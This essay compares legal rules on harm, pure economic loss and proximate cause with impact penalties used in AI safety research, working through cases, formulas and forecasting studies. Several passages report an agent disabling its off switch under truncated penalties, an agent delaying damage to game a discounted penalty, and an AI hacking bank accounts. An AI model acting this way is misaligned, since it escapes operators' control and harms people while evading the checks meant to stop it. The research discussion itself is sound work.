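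Neighbours can also take away light and views without paying for them. *Fontainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc.* (1959), decided by Florida's District Court of Appeal, concerned two luxury hotels in Miami Beach. The Fontainebleau was adding a 14-storey tower whose shadow would cover the pool and sunbathing areas of the Eden Roc next door on winter afternoons. A trial judge stopped the work on the principle that no one may use his property to injure another. The appeal court reversed the decision, holding that the principle protects only a neighbour's "lawful rights" and that no American court had recognized a right to light from across a neighbour's land without a contract or statute. It also held that, because the tower served a useful purpose, it did not matter if the owners had built it partly out of spite. The court added that the city could change its zoning rules if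 the public wanted sunlight on its beaches.

Pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's own body or property, is the hardest exemption to explain. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint*, a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the firm that had chartered the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. Holmes (1927), writing for the US Supreme Court, held that someone who damages another person's property is not liable to a third party merely because the owner had a contract with that party that the wrongdoer did not know about.

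In *Spartan Steel and Alloys Ltd. v Martin & Co (Contractors) Ltd* (1972), road workers in Birmingham carelessly cut the cable that supplied a steel factory, leaving it without power for 14 hours. The factory had to pour a batch of molten metal out of its furnace, which reduced the metal's value by £368 and cost the factory £400 in profit. It also lost £1,767 in profit on four more batches that it could have melted that night. The Court of Appeal allowed the £368 and the £400 but, by two to one, refused the £1,767. Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented because he considered the £1,767 loss just as direct and foreseeable a result of the carelessness as the £400 loss.

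### Why courts leave these losses alone

The liberty to compete explains why the law does not count the losses in the school and mill cases as harm. If everyone who lost customers to a competitor could sue, nobody could open a shop in a street that already had one. A similar liberty to build explains the hotel case. Neither liberty explains the cable case, because the contractors admitted negligence and nobody wants to protect a freedom to dig carelessly.

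In the cable case, courts rely mostly on a fear of unlimited liability. Lord Denning, who gave the leading judgment in the Court of Appeal, wrote that a power cut affects a multitude of people, that claims would be endless and nearly impossible to check, and that it was better for many people to bear small losses than for one contractor to bear them all. He also thought that most people put up with a power cut and work harder the next day, and that the law should encourage this healthy attitude. This factory already ran day and night, so it could not have made up the lost work that way.

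Cuéllar (2019), in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, relied on a similar fear. A leak from an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles lasted four months, and about 15,000 people left the area. Businesses within five miles sued over lost customers. The California Supreme Court accepted that liability encourages care, but found no workable way to decide which businesses to compensate. Cuéllar compared the businesses to a child whose parent is disabled in an accident. The same court had refused to compensate such a child for losing the parent's companionship, largely because siblings, friends and colleagues lose something too, although no one doubted that the child suffered. The law firm Horvitz & Levy (2019), which had filed a brief in the gas case, noted that the court called its own rule the "least-worst".

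In *Keep It Simple* (2006), Bernstein objects that this explains only some of the cases, because American courts have turned away many claimants who could state exactly what they had lost. She argues instead that ordinary people, including jurors, have to be able to follow accident law, and that sorting good financial claims from bad ones is too complicated for them.

Some economists defend the rule by arguing that many of these losses are only transfers. If a café's customers go elsewhere after an accident, another café gains roughly what the first one loses, and society as a whole is no poorer. William Bishop made this argument, but Rizzo (1982) complained in *The Economic Loss Problem* that its many qualifications made the basic claim hard to identify. Parisi, Palmer and Bussani (2005) conclude in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss* that courts should compensate an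 economic loss only to the extent that society loses too.

By that test, the outcome for the steel factory should have depended on whether its competitors had spare capacity. If one of them had an idle furnace and made the four batches instead, the £1,767 moved from one firm to another. If every furnace was already in use, nobody made the steel and the loss was real. Bernstein cites critics who say the argument assumes spare capacity without good reason.

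Whether a loss is only a transfer is also a poor guide to what people may do to one another. A thief who takes £100 leaves the total amount of money unchanged, but theft is clearly wrong. Economists can reply that theft makes people spend money on locks and guards, but competition also makes people spend money on advertising. The law punishes the thief and not the better baker partly because the victim owned the £100, whereas the old baker never owned the customers.

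### Feinberg's definition of harm

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to make precise Mill's principle that the state may restrict people's liberty to prevent harm to others. A person has an interest in something if he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. For the purposes of Mill's principle, Feinberg counted a setback to an interest as harm only if it was also a wrong. Someone who loses a fair race suffers a setback but is not harmed in this sense, because no one has wronged him. A broken promise that happens to leave the other person better off is not a harm either, because the wrong causes no setback.

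On his fuller definition, A harms B if A's action sets back B's interest, A intended this or was reckless or negligent about it, A had no justification or excuse, and the action violated B's right. The schoolmasters' income and the Eden Roc's sunshine were plainly interests that the defendants set back, so the definition excludes these losses only because they were not "wrongful".

The steel factory is a harder case, because the contractors were negligent and had no excuse. If they did not wrong the factory, it must have had no right that other people take care not to interrupt its supply. But someone could equally use Feinberg's definition to conclude that the contractors did harm the factory, and that the court refused compensation for practical reasons. The definition fits both views because it takes people's rights as given, so anyone using it to decide which losses an agent may ignore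 must first decide what rights people have.

### Penalizing losses, or all changes

Impact penalties contain a cruder filter. Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility are both versions of one formula:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $x$ runs over states or goals, $V_x$ is how well the agent could reach or achieve each one, and $w_x$ is its weight. The function $f$ determines which differences count. A truncated penalty uses $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$ and counts only reductions, while an absolute penalty uses $f(d) = |d|$ and counts every change. Relative reachability originally used a truncated penalty and attainable utility used an absolute one, but a designer can combine either measure with either function.

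Suppose an agent could open a better bakery next to an old one, or break the old baker's oven. The invented figures below show how well it could achieve three auxiliary goals after each action, with each goal weighted one third.

| | Do nothing | Open a better bakery | Break the old oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old bakery busy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Supply the street with good bread | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
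| Keep the street quiet | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Truncated penalty | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Absolute penalty | 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The truncated penalty is the same for honest competition and for sabotage. The absolute penalty is almost twice as high for the honest competitor as for the saboteur, because it also counts the improvement in the bread. Hankford would have allowed the new bakery and punished the sabotage.

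A designer could let gains offset losses by using $f(d) = d$. The penalty for the new bakery would then be only 0.03, while the penalty for the broken oven would still be 0.20. This applies the economists' argument about transfers and has the same weakness. An agent that robbed one person to enrich another would receive little or no penalty, and an agent that made itself more capable would be rewarded.

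Leaving an agent's gains unpenalized is dangerous. When Krakovna and colleagues ran an off-switch test with inaction as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch under truncated penalties but not under absolute ones. If the agent does nothing, the episode ends and it can achieve nothing more, so its average score on the auxiliary goals might be 0. If it disables the switch, the average might be 0.8. The truncated penalty for disabling the switch is then $\max(0 - 0.8, 0) = 0$, while the absolute penalty is $|0 - 0.8| = 0.8$.

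The result depends on the details of the test. No version of the penalty led the agent to disable the switch when the baseline was the starting state, probably because disabling it was irreversible. The pattern also did not appear on another board, where an interruption left the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode. The researchers had no results of their own for the stepwise baseline, because their method assumed that actions have predictable outcomes, which was not true on this board.

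A truncated penalty can let an agent escape control by disabling its off switch, while an absolute penalty penalizes it for baking better bread. The formula treats both as increases in what the agent can do, although better bread benefits customers and a disabled switch makes the agent harder to stop. A designer could give more weight to goals that involve resisting the agent's operators and less to bread, but would then be choosing weights based on what people want.

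An absolute penalty also treats good and bad changes alike. In the chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe, suppose two reactions each earn 100 points, but one releases 1 tonne of mostly toxic waste and the other releases 10 tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of $\beta$ points per tonne, the toxic reaction scores $100 - \beta$ and the harmless one $100 - 10\beta$. The toxic reaction scores higher at every positive $\beta$, and once $\beta$ passes 100 the agent shuts the plant down rather than run either reaction.

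Attainable utility can avoid this problem because the designer can choose goals that toxic waste would obstruct and oxygen would not. Lindner and colleagues accept this but point out that the designer must then describe what people value in every state the plant might reach. Designers originally used a penalty to avoid that task.

### Whether a designer could write a list of exemptions

A designer might instead copy the law and list the losses that an agent may cause freely. The strongest argument for such a list is that it could classify losses by how they come about, so the agent would not need to judge how much they matter. The designer could exempt any loss that reaches a person only because other people freely chose to deal with someone else, and count any loss that comes from physical damage to the person's body or property. The old baker's loss of customers to the new bakery would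 then be exempt, while damage to his oven would count. The exceptions for fraud and force have also been fairly stable, and Mill's list is nearly the same as the one in the *Mogul Steamship* case.

Courts already apply something like this rule to economic loss. Lord Denning thought claims for physical damage would be few, easy to prove and easy to check. An engineer would want those qualities too. If Bernstein is right that the rule survives because a juror can follow it, a programmer should be able to write much of it as code.

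But a designer can't apply even this rule without knowing what belongs to whom. The Fontainebleau's shadow physically changed the Eden Roc's land, but the District Court of Appeal of Florida did not count that as a legal harm. English law can protect a window's light after 20 uninterrupted years, but the court noted that American courts had unanimously rejected that doctrine. The cut cable was physical damage too, but the factory didn't own the cable. According to a comparison Bernstein quotes, Germany, England and the United States have a rule against recovering pure economic loss, while France, Italy and the Netherlands do not. A factory could therefore recover a purely economic loss from a power cut in France but not in England, so the designer would have to choose which country's law to copy.

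Exceptions create the same difficulty within one legal system. In California, a restaurant could recover its lost profits from a builder who finished work on its premises late, even though the landlord had hired the builder. According to Cuéllar, this was because the work was meant to benefit the restaurant. An agent applying this exception would have to know the purpose of a contract between two other parties.

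By adopting one country's rules as they stand, a designer could write a usable list without making new moral judgments. The list would still rest on decisions by that country's judges and legislators about what people may do to each other. It would also include exemptions that courts created because they could not handle the claims, such as the one for the disabled parent's child. An agent that only has to predict losses, not hear evidence about them in court, has less reason to ignore that child.

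The list might also exempt too much when an agent acts on a much larger scale than the people it was written for. Lord Denning was willing to leave the losses from a power cut with the customers partly because the supply usually returns within hours and the losses are small. A system that managed thousands of construction sites could cause such cuts every day, and the list would still exempt the losses from each one.

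## How far responsibility reaches: proximate cause

Once a court accepts that a loss counts as harm, it must still connect the loss to what the defendant did. It usually starts with the but-for test, checking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. That test alone would make people liable for far too much, because the consequences of any act continue indefinitely. Courts therefore also limit which consequences people are liable for, and lawyers call this limit proximate cause or scope of liability. The designer of an impact penalty needs a limit too, and a common choice is a discount that gives later effects less weight.

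### The but-for test

Stewarts' *Causation* (2021), a law firm's guide, illustrates the but-for test with a case against a London hospital. A man came to the casualty department with stomach pains and sickness, and the hospital negligently sent him home. He died later that day of arsenic poisoning. His widow's claim failed because the evidence showed that he would have died even if doctors had treated him promptly.

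Like the but-for test in law, a penalty with an inaction baseline compares what happened with what would have happened without the act. This comparison gives the wrong answer when two causes are each enough to do the damage. If two careless people start separate fires, and either fire alone would have burned down a house, each can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway. Courts generally hold both liable. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), a case about business insurance for closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, the UK Supreme Court accepted that each case of the disease was a cause of the national restrictions, although no single case was necessary or sufficient for them.

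Impact penalties have no such exception. Suppose two agents each release enough waste to kill all the fish in a river. Each agent's inaction baseline includes the other's waste, so the fish die in that baseline too, and neither agent is penalized for their deaths. A designer could use a baseline in which both agents are idle, but would then have to decide how to divide the loss between them.

### Direct harm and foreseeable harm

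In *Re Polemis* (1921), dock workers dropped a plank into a ship's hold. Petrol had leaked from the cargo, the plank struck a spark, and the burning vapour destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have expected a spark, though a falling plank could be expected to do some damage. The English Court of Appeal held the firm that had chartered the ship liable for the whole loss, because the fire was the direct result of a careless act.

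New York's highest court decided *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* in 1928. Two railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his parcel, which was wrapped in newspaper and contained fireworks. The fireworks exploded when the parcel fell, and some scales at the other end of the platform toppled onto Helen Palsgraf. A jury awarded her $6,000, but the court reversed the award by four votes to three. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the guards might have wronged the man by endangering his parcel, but had not wronged Palsgraf, because she was standing far away and nothing about the parcel suggested any danger to her. He decided the case on the question of duty and did not rule on proximate cause.

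William Andrews, dissenting, thought that a careless person wrongs everyone the carelessness injures, including people nobody would have expected to be in danger. He therefore needed another way to limit liability. He wrote that courts decline to trace events beyond a certain point for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice: "This is not logic. It is practical politics." His example was New York's rule on fires. If a negligent railway set fire to a man's haystack, and sparks from it burned his house and his neighbour's, the railway had to pay him but not the neighbour, though it had harmed the neighbour just as directly. Andrews defended the need for courts to draw a line somewhere, but not the exact place where they had drawn it.

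*The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* (1961) rejected the rule in *Polemis*. Furnace oil from the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled into Sydney Harbour and drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Molten metal ignited some cotton waste in the water, the oil caught fire, and the wharf burned. The trial judge had found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, held that the operators were not liable for the fire, because a careless person is liable only for damage of a kind they could reasonably have foreseen.

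### The scope-of-risk test

The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law American courts often follow, restated the limit in section 29 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010). A person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In the Institute's example, a hunter hands his loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. This would not have happened if he had kept the gun, but handing it to her was careless because she might shoot someone. He is therefore not liable for the broken toe, which did not result from that risk, though he would be liable if she had shot someone.

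The test limits the kinds of harm a defendant is liable for, but places little limit on their extent. Under the thin-skull rule, a defendant who causes an injury within the scope of the risk pays for all of it, even if the victim was unusually fragile. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip. The tissue was already precancerous, the burn set off a cancer, and he died three years later. His employer was liable for the death, although only the burn was foreseeable.

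A person can remain liable for harm even when someone else's later act helps cause it. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025), an environmental law blog post, gives the example of a landlord who refuses to repair the lock on a tenant's door. He may be liable if a burglar breaks in, because the lock is there to prevent burglary. The results are less predictable when the later act has less to do with the original risk. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a London council's contractors broke a water main and undermined a house, the occupants left, and squatters moved in and wrecked it. The Court of Appeal refused to make the council pay for the squatters' damage. Lord Denning said that duty, remoteness and causation are all devices for limiting liability, and "ultimately it is a question of policy for the judges to decide."

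People judge causation by more than closeness to the harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people online to rate how far a user and an AI system had each caused a theft, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the user told the system only to make money and it chose to hack bank accounts, participants gave the system about 80 and the user about 51. When the user told it to hack the accounts, they gave the user 82 and the system 62, although the system still carried out the theft. Participants in this second version thought the theft about as unlikely without the user as without the system, so a but-for comparison would not have separated the two. The study used a single invented story with about 50 people in each version, and it measured intuitions rather than recommending a rule.

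### How an impact penalty limits its reach

The stepwise inaction baseline, which replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing, misses delayed harm if the designer compares only present states. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. Just after the action, the vase is still whole. By the time it falls off and breaks, the agent's earlier action is part of the baseline, so the vase is broken there too and the agent is never penalized.

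Their remedy is the inaction rollout. The designer runs a model of the world forward from the actual state on the assumption that the agent does nothing more, then does the same from the baseline state, and compares the two futures. If the vase breaks two steps later, it breaks only in the future that follows the agent's action. Let $V_x(s)$ be, as before, how well the agent could reach or achieve $x$ from state $s$, and let $s^{(k)}$ be the state after $k$ further steps of inaction. The value of a whole rollout is

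$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x(s^{(k)})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1, and the penalty uses $RV_x$ wherever it would otherwise use $V_x$. Suppose an action lowers $V_x$ by an amount $\Delta$, permanently, but only from $K$ steps later. The difference between the two rollouts is then

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=K}^{\infty}\gamma^k \Delta = \gamma^K \Delta$$

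With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a vase that breaks after two steps counts for 0.98 of one that breaks at once. A loss 100 steps away counts for about 0.37, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01. Turner and colleagues used a sharper limit, comparing the two futures at a single later step. Krakovna's group point out that this ignores any effect that begins after that step.

Discounting is useful in practice because it keeps the infinite sum finite and gives less weight to a model's distant predictions, which are usually less accurate. But the discount depends only on the delay, so it reduces a harm that is sure to happen by the same factor as a doubtful one equally far off. The table applies the discount to some of the legal examples, with one step per day. The delays for the shooting and the burglary are invented.

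| Harm | Delay | Weight at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Within the scope of the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child drops the gun on her toe | None | 1 | No |
| The child shoots a neighbour | 7 days | 0.93 | Yes |
| A burglar uses the broken lock | 100 days | 0.37 | Yes |
| The burned worker dies of cancer | 3 years | 0.00002 | Yes |

The toe, which the hunter does not have to pay for, has the highest weight, and the death has almost none. The weights also depend on how long a step lasts. If an engineer made each step a year long, the death would keep 97% of its weight, even though nothing about the worker or his employer would have changed.

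A discount may also lead an agent to delay damage instead of avoiding it. Suppose smashing a vase brings a penalty of 10 points, going around it loses the agent 2 points of reward, and pushing it onto a belt that drops it after 300 steps loses no reward. The rollout penalty for using the belt is only about 0.5 points, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05, so the agent uses the belt. Under the stepwise baseline, it receives no further penalty when the vase breaks.

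Courts take time into account. Andrews listed remoteness in time and space among the things a judge might consider, and statutes set deadlines for bringing a claim. But a claimant who meets the deadline does not get a smaller award just because the injury took years to appear.

### Whether a designer could use the scope-of-risk test

Part of the scope-of-risk test looks programmable. The program would remove the feature that made the act wrongful and check whether the harm becomes less likely. A dropped gun is just as likely to break a toe unloaded as loaded, so the broken toe is outside the scope.

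Comparing probabilities can give a different answer from comparing outcomes. In *Berry v Sugar Notch Borough* (Pennsylvania, 1899), a tram driver was breaking the speed limit when a tree fell on his tram. At the legal speed the tram would have been somewhere else, so his speeding was a but-for cause of the accident. The court nevertheless held that the speeding did not defeat his claim against the borough, because he was under the tree at that moment by chance. Although speeding makes collisions more likely, it does not make a tram more likely to be hit by a falling tree.

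Both comparisons require the programmer to know which feature of the act was wrongful. In the tram case an ordinance identified that feature, and in the gun case a shared view of how a careful adult behaves around children does. An impact penalty is supposed to work where nobody has written such rules. If its baseline is doing nothing, the comparison removes the whole act of handing over the gun, not just its wrongful feature. The toe is less likely to break under that baseline, so the penalty counts the broken toe.

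Courts limit liability partly because it would be unfair to make a defendant pay large damages for a freakish accident. That reason doesn't carry over to an agent choosing what to do, since the agent pays no damages, and its designer may want it to avoid the broken toe as well as the shooting. But there is still reason to limit the agent's responsibility, because the effects of most useful acts depend partly on other people's decisions. An agent that took responsibility for all of those decisions could hardly sell anyone a kitchen knife, since the buyer might use it to hurt someone.

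### A railway in Utah

Environmental review is closer to the agent's position than tort law is, because officials must assess a project's effects before anyone has caused them, and must decide how far to look. In *Department of Transportation v Public Citizen* (2004), the US Supreme Court considered an agency that was writing safety rules for Mexican trucks. The President had decided to let the trucks in, and the agency had no power to keep them out, so the Court held that it did not have to study the pollution they would bring. The Court said that the National Environmental Policy Act requires a reasonably close causal relationship between an action and an effect, like proximate cause in tort, and that an agency is not a "legally relevant cause" of an effect it lacks the statutory power to prevent.

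*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new lines, had written a full environmental impact statement. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition*, the Board acknowledged that more drilling was a foreseeable result and estimated the emissions from burning the oil, but did not study the effects of drilling and refining in detail. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that it should have.

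The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight, accepted that a review may have to cover effects far from the project, such as run-off that harms fish many miles down a river. But he held that a separate project, such as an oil well or a refinery, "breaks the chain of proximate causation", and that neither but-for causation nor foreseeability by itself restores it. He added that agencies need not analyse projects they do not regulate, and that courts should defer to agencies about where a review stops. In October 2025 the appeal court sent the case back to the Board to deal with other legal errors, and left the railway's approval in force meanwhile.

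Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (The Regulatory Review) that Kavanaugh used the vocabulary of proximate cause more to state his conclusions than to reach them. Kavanaugh never asked whether a tort court would consider the causal chain broken just because someone else had to act. Farber also notes that the Board readily followed the same chain when it counted the railway's benefits, which included an oil boom in the basin. If the Board had rejected the railway, he thinks the owners of the oil rights could have sued, because the Court would have traced their losses to that decision.

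The Legal Planet post builds on an article that Farber co-wrote, so it is not an independent criticism, but it adds two points. The first answers the Court's statement that a modest railway should not become a scapegoat for everything from drilling to refinery emissions. Unlatching a gate is also a modest act, but someone who lets a bull into a crowded fairground that way is still responsible for the injuries. The second concerns the Court's acceptance that closely related projects may count as one, for which it cited an earlier case about a ski resort and the houses that would follow it. Those houses would have been on private land under state and local regulation, so the federal agency in that case had no authority over them either.

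Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result for a better reason. A railway is a common carrier, which must accept any lawful cargo. The Board's statute did not allow it to reject a line because of harm the cargo might do later, so a study of drilling and refining could not have changed its decision. This argument holds even if the railway causes the drilling.

### An oil well in Surrey

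A year earlier, the UK Supreme Court had faced a similar question about six oil wells at Horse Hill in Surrey. The developer's assessment covered greenhouse gases released at the site during 20 years of production, but not those from burning the oil. Surrey County Council accepted this and gave permission. In *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the court held by three votes to two that the permission was unlawful. All parties agreed that someone would inevitably burn the oil, and the council had an estimate of the resulting emissions, about 10.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

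Lord Leggatt, for the majority, treated the question as one of causation. *The Downstream Effects of Finch* (Kimblin, 2025) describes three tests he considered: whether the emissions would occur but for the project, whether the project was both necessary and sufficient for them, and whether any later act was out of the ordinary. Because the oil would inevitably be burned, all three tests were met, and he did not choose between them. A few months later, a court applied the judgment to a coal mine at Whitehaven and did not choose between the tests either, for the same reason.

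Under the majority's ruling, an authority need not assess effects that are conjectural or too small to matter. A steelworks would not have to answer for the emissions of every aircraft that contains its steel, because steel has many uses and nobody can predict how a given batch will be used. Refining, however, did not break the link between extracting the oil and burning it, because refining does not change what the oil is for. Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that national governments should deal with emissions from burning fuel and that a local planning authority should not base its decisions on them.

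### What explains the difference

The authorities had different powers. Surrey County Council could take the emissions into account and refuse permission, while the Board could not refuse a railway because of its cargo. On this explanation, US law might treat an oil well much as the UK court did. Columbia Law School argues that US agencies that lease public land for drilling have a wide enough mandate to consider the effects of burning the fuel, and may therefore have to assess them.

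The wording of the statutes explains less, because both could cover the burning of oil. The UK regulations cover a project's direct and indirect significant effects, including those on climate, and the US Act covers reasonably foreseeable effects. *A duty to assess an oil project's downstream greenhouse gas emissions* (Mayer and Slowik, 2025) reports that courts applying laws based on the same European directive have also disagreed. A Scottish court held in 2021 that the emissions from burning a North Sea field's oil were too remote to assess, while an Oslo court held in 2024 that such emissions had to be assessed. Within the Surrey case, the High Court thought the emissions could never count, the Court of Appeal thought the council could decide, and the Supreme Court held that they must count.

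The last of these disagreements is partly about who should draw the line. The US majority left that largely to each agency. All five UK judges rejected that approach because it would allow two councils to give opposite answers about identical wells and both be right.

In both countries, the judges largely agreed about what would physically happen. Andrews's remark about practical politics fits both decisions, though the UK majority would probably resist that description, since they presented their answer as plain causation. Even that answer needed limits. Mayer and Slowik note that burning the oil may also produce particles that briefly cool the region, and that cheaper oil may speed up economic growth, which would raise emissions but also leave people with more money for climate policy. Someone has to decide that such effects are too remote or too trivial to assess.

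An impact penalty would not have reproduced either decision. With a daily step and a discount factor of 0.99, carbon dioxide released a year after the agent's action would count for less than 3% of its full weight, even if its release were certain. An inaction baseline would also give a lower figure than the UK's 10.6 million tonnes, because it would count only the project's effect on world emissions, not all the emissions from its oil. In the UK Supreme Court judgment, Lord Leggatt cited research which found that each barrel left in the ground in one place reduces world consumption by only 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run, because other producers supply part of the difference. If emissions fall in the same proportion, the project's but-for effect would be between about 2.1 and 6.4 million tonnes.

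The Board's reason for ignoring the oil wells would be even harder to build into a penalty. The Board was physically able to prevent the extra drilling by refusing to approve the line, and only its legal duties ruled that out. A penalty that compares approval with inaction would therefore count the drilling against it. An agent that runs a warehouse and must ship whatever customers order is in a similar position, while one that may turn orders down is more like the council. If each ships the same drum of pesticide to the same farm, the model predicts the same bee deaths. To treat the two agents differently, the designer has to specify in the model which of them was free to refuse.

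## What an agent should have foreseen, and agents that foresee more than people

The hunter who handed a child his loaded gun was careless because he should have foreseen that she might shoot someone. Courts decide what a defendant should have foreseen by asking what precautions a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. An artificial agent may be able to predict risks that a reasonable person would not notice.

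### The reasonable person and the Hand formula

In the English case of *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire. He replied that he would chance it, and then built a chimney inside the haystack. The haystack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. The man argued that he was not intelligent enough to have known better, but the court made him pay. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) uses the case to explain that the standard is objective, meaning that a court asks what a reasonable person would have done, even if the defendant was incapable of it. The reasonable person is also not the average person, since average people sometimes do unreasonable things, such as texting while driving.

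The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. As Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, state it, a defendant who omits a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a precaution costs 50 and would prevent a loss of 10,000. If the general estimate of the risk is 0.1%, the expected loss is 10, so a reasonable person may skip the precaution. The precaution becomes worthwhile once the risk passes 0.5%. An agent that knows the risk at this site is 2% expects a loss of 200, so it has to take the precaution.

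People who disagree about what matters could still agree on $P$ more easily than on $L$, because setting $L$ means expressing a burn or a ruined view in the same units as the cost of preventing it.

The agent cannot rely on the general estimate, because courts expect people with superior knowledge to use it. Mukherjee and Chang cite section 12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, under which a court takes account of any skills or knowledge that exceed most people's. Expertise therefore raises the care a person owes, although low intelligence does not lower it, as the case of the man with the haystack showed. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) writes that courts hold professional racing drivers and newly licensed teenagers to the same standard, which is hard to reconcile with section 12. He adds that courts do consider the knowledge typical of a defendant's occupation,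 so they might expect someone who designs AI models to know as much as a person with a doctorate in machine learning.

Holding people to what they know makes economic sense because a general estimate of risk can hide large differences between sites. Suppose the 0.1% is an average over 1,000 sites, of which 50 have a 2% risk and the others have none. Protecting every site would cost 50,000 and prevent an expected loss of 10,000. An agent that can identify the 50 dangerous sites can prevent the same loss for 2,500.

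Finding out which sites are dangerous also costs something. If a forecast costs 5 per site, the total rises to 7,500, still less than the expected loss. If it costs 8, the total is 10,500, and protecting nothing would be cheaper. So as forecasts become cheaper, failing to make them can become careless. Hand reached a similar conclusion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), holding that tugboat operators should have carried radio receivers to pick up weather warnings, although this was not industry custom. Choi limits such duties. He thinks a reasonable AI developer would have to know the common techniques, but would not have to adopt new research that few people yet use.

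### When ignorance no longer limits responsibility

Foreseeability limits liability partly because people foresee so little. The defendants in *Wagon Mound* would have had a much weaker defence if they had known how furnace oil behaves, as would the railroad in *Palsgraf* if it had had a scanner that showed the fireworks.

Some limits would remain, because a precaution might still cost more than the loss it prevents, or a harm might lie outside the risks that made the conduct wrongful. But an agent that foresees more has more harms to add up. Suppose a delivery carries 1,000 separate risks, each with a 0.01% chance of a loss of 1,000, and cancelling it would cost 50. A person who thinks of ten of those risks expects a loss of 1 and makes the delivery, while an agent that counts them all expects a loss of 100 and cancels.

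That may be the right decision. But if the agent foresees distant benefits equally well, it should also count the benefits that would be lost by cancelling, and these may outweigh the extra risks. The Hand formula includes such losses in the burden of a precaution. An impact penalty either ignores the benefits or counts them as further impact, depending on its design.

### How well AI systems forecast

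Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest for people and machines. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won before. An AI system had come third in the spring contest, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, who works with the company that entered that system. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

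Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals outscored every bot. The bots varied widely in skill, and a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals.

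The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) provides similar evidence. Several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

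A system that forecasts as well as professionals can foresee much more than the reasonable person. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual design as an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. This is slower and more expensive than normal use, but a company could run it before thousands of decisions, whereas it could hardly consult a panel of professionals that often.

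These results come from forecasts of public events, mostly weeks or months ahead. The forecasters had no part in causing the events, so the contests do not measure how well an agent predicts the effects of its own actions. They give even less reason to think that an agent could predict those effects years ahead.

### The butterfly problem

Even so, an agent that could predict its distant effects would have a problem under an impact penalty. Weather is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance grows until the whole system differs in detail from what it would have been (the butterfly effect). If a robot walks across a field, it moves the air, and by next year rain will fall on different days than if the robot had stood still.

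Lindner and colleagues argue that in a chaotic environment almost any action leads to a state very different from either inaction baseline. A strong penalty therefore stops the agent from doing anything. A weaker one lets it act, but may also let it do serious damage, because the penalty cannot distinguish the damage from the chaotic changes that follow almost any action.

They add that the push toward inaction is stronger for agents that predict better. Turner's attainable-utility formula can show why. Each $Q$ is an expected total, so a model that treats next year's weather as random gives the same totals whether the robot walks or stands still. A model that could predict every gust would give different totals for any auxiliary goal that depends on the weather, so the same walk would incur a larger penalty.

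A designer could make the agent worse at predicting, but Lindner and colleagues reject this because an agent needs to predict harm to avoid it. Discounting later effects does not solve the problem either. With one step per day and a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent change that begins after 30 days keeps 74% of its weight.

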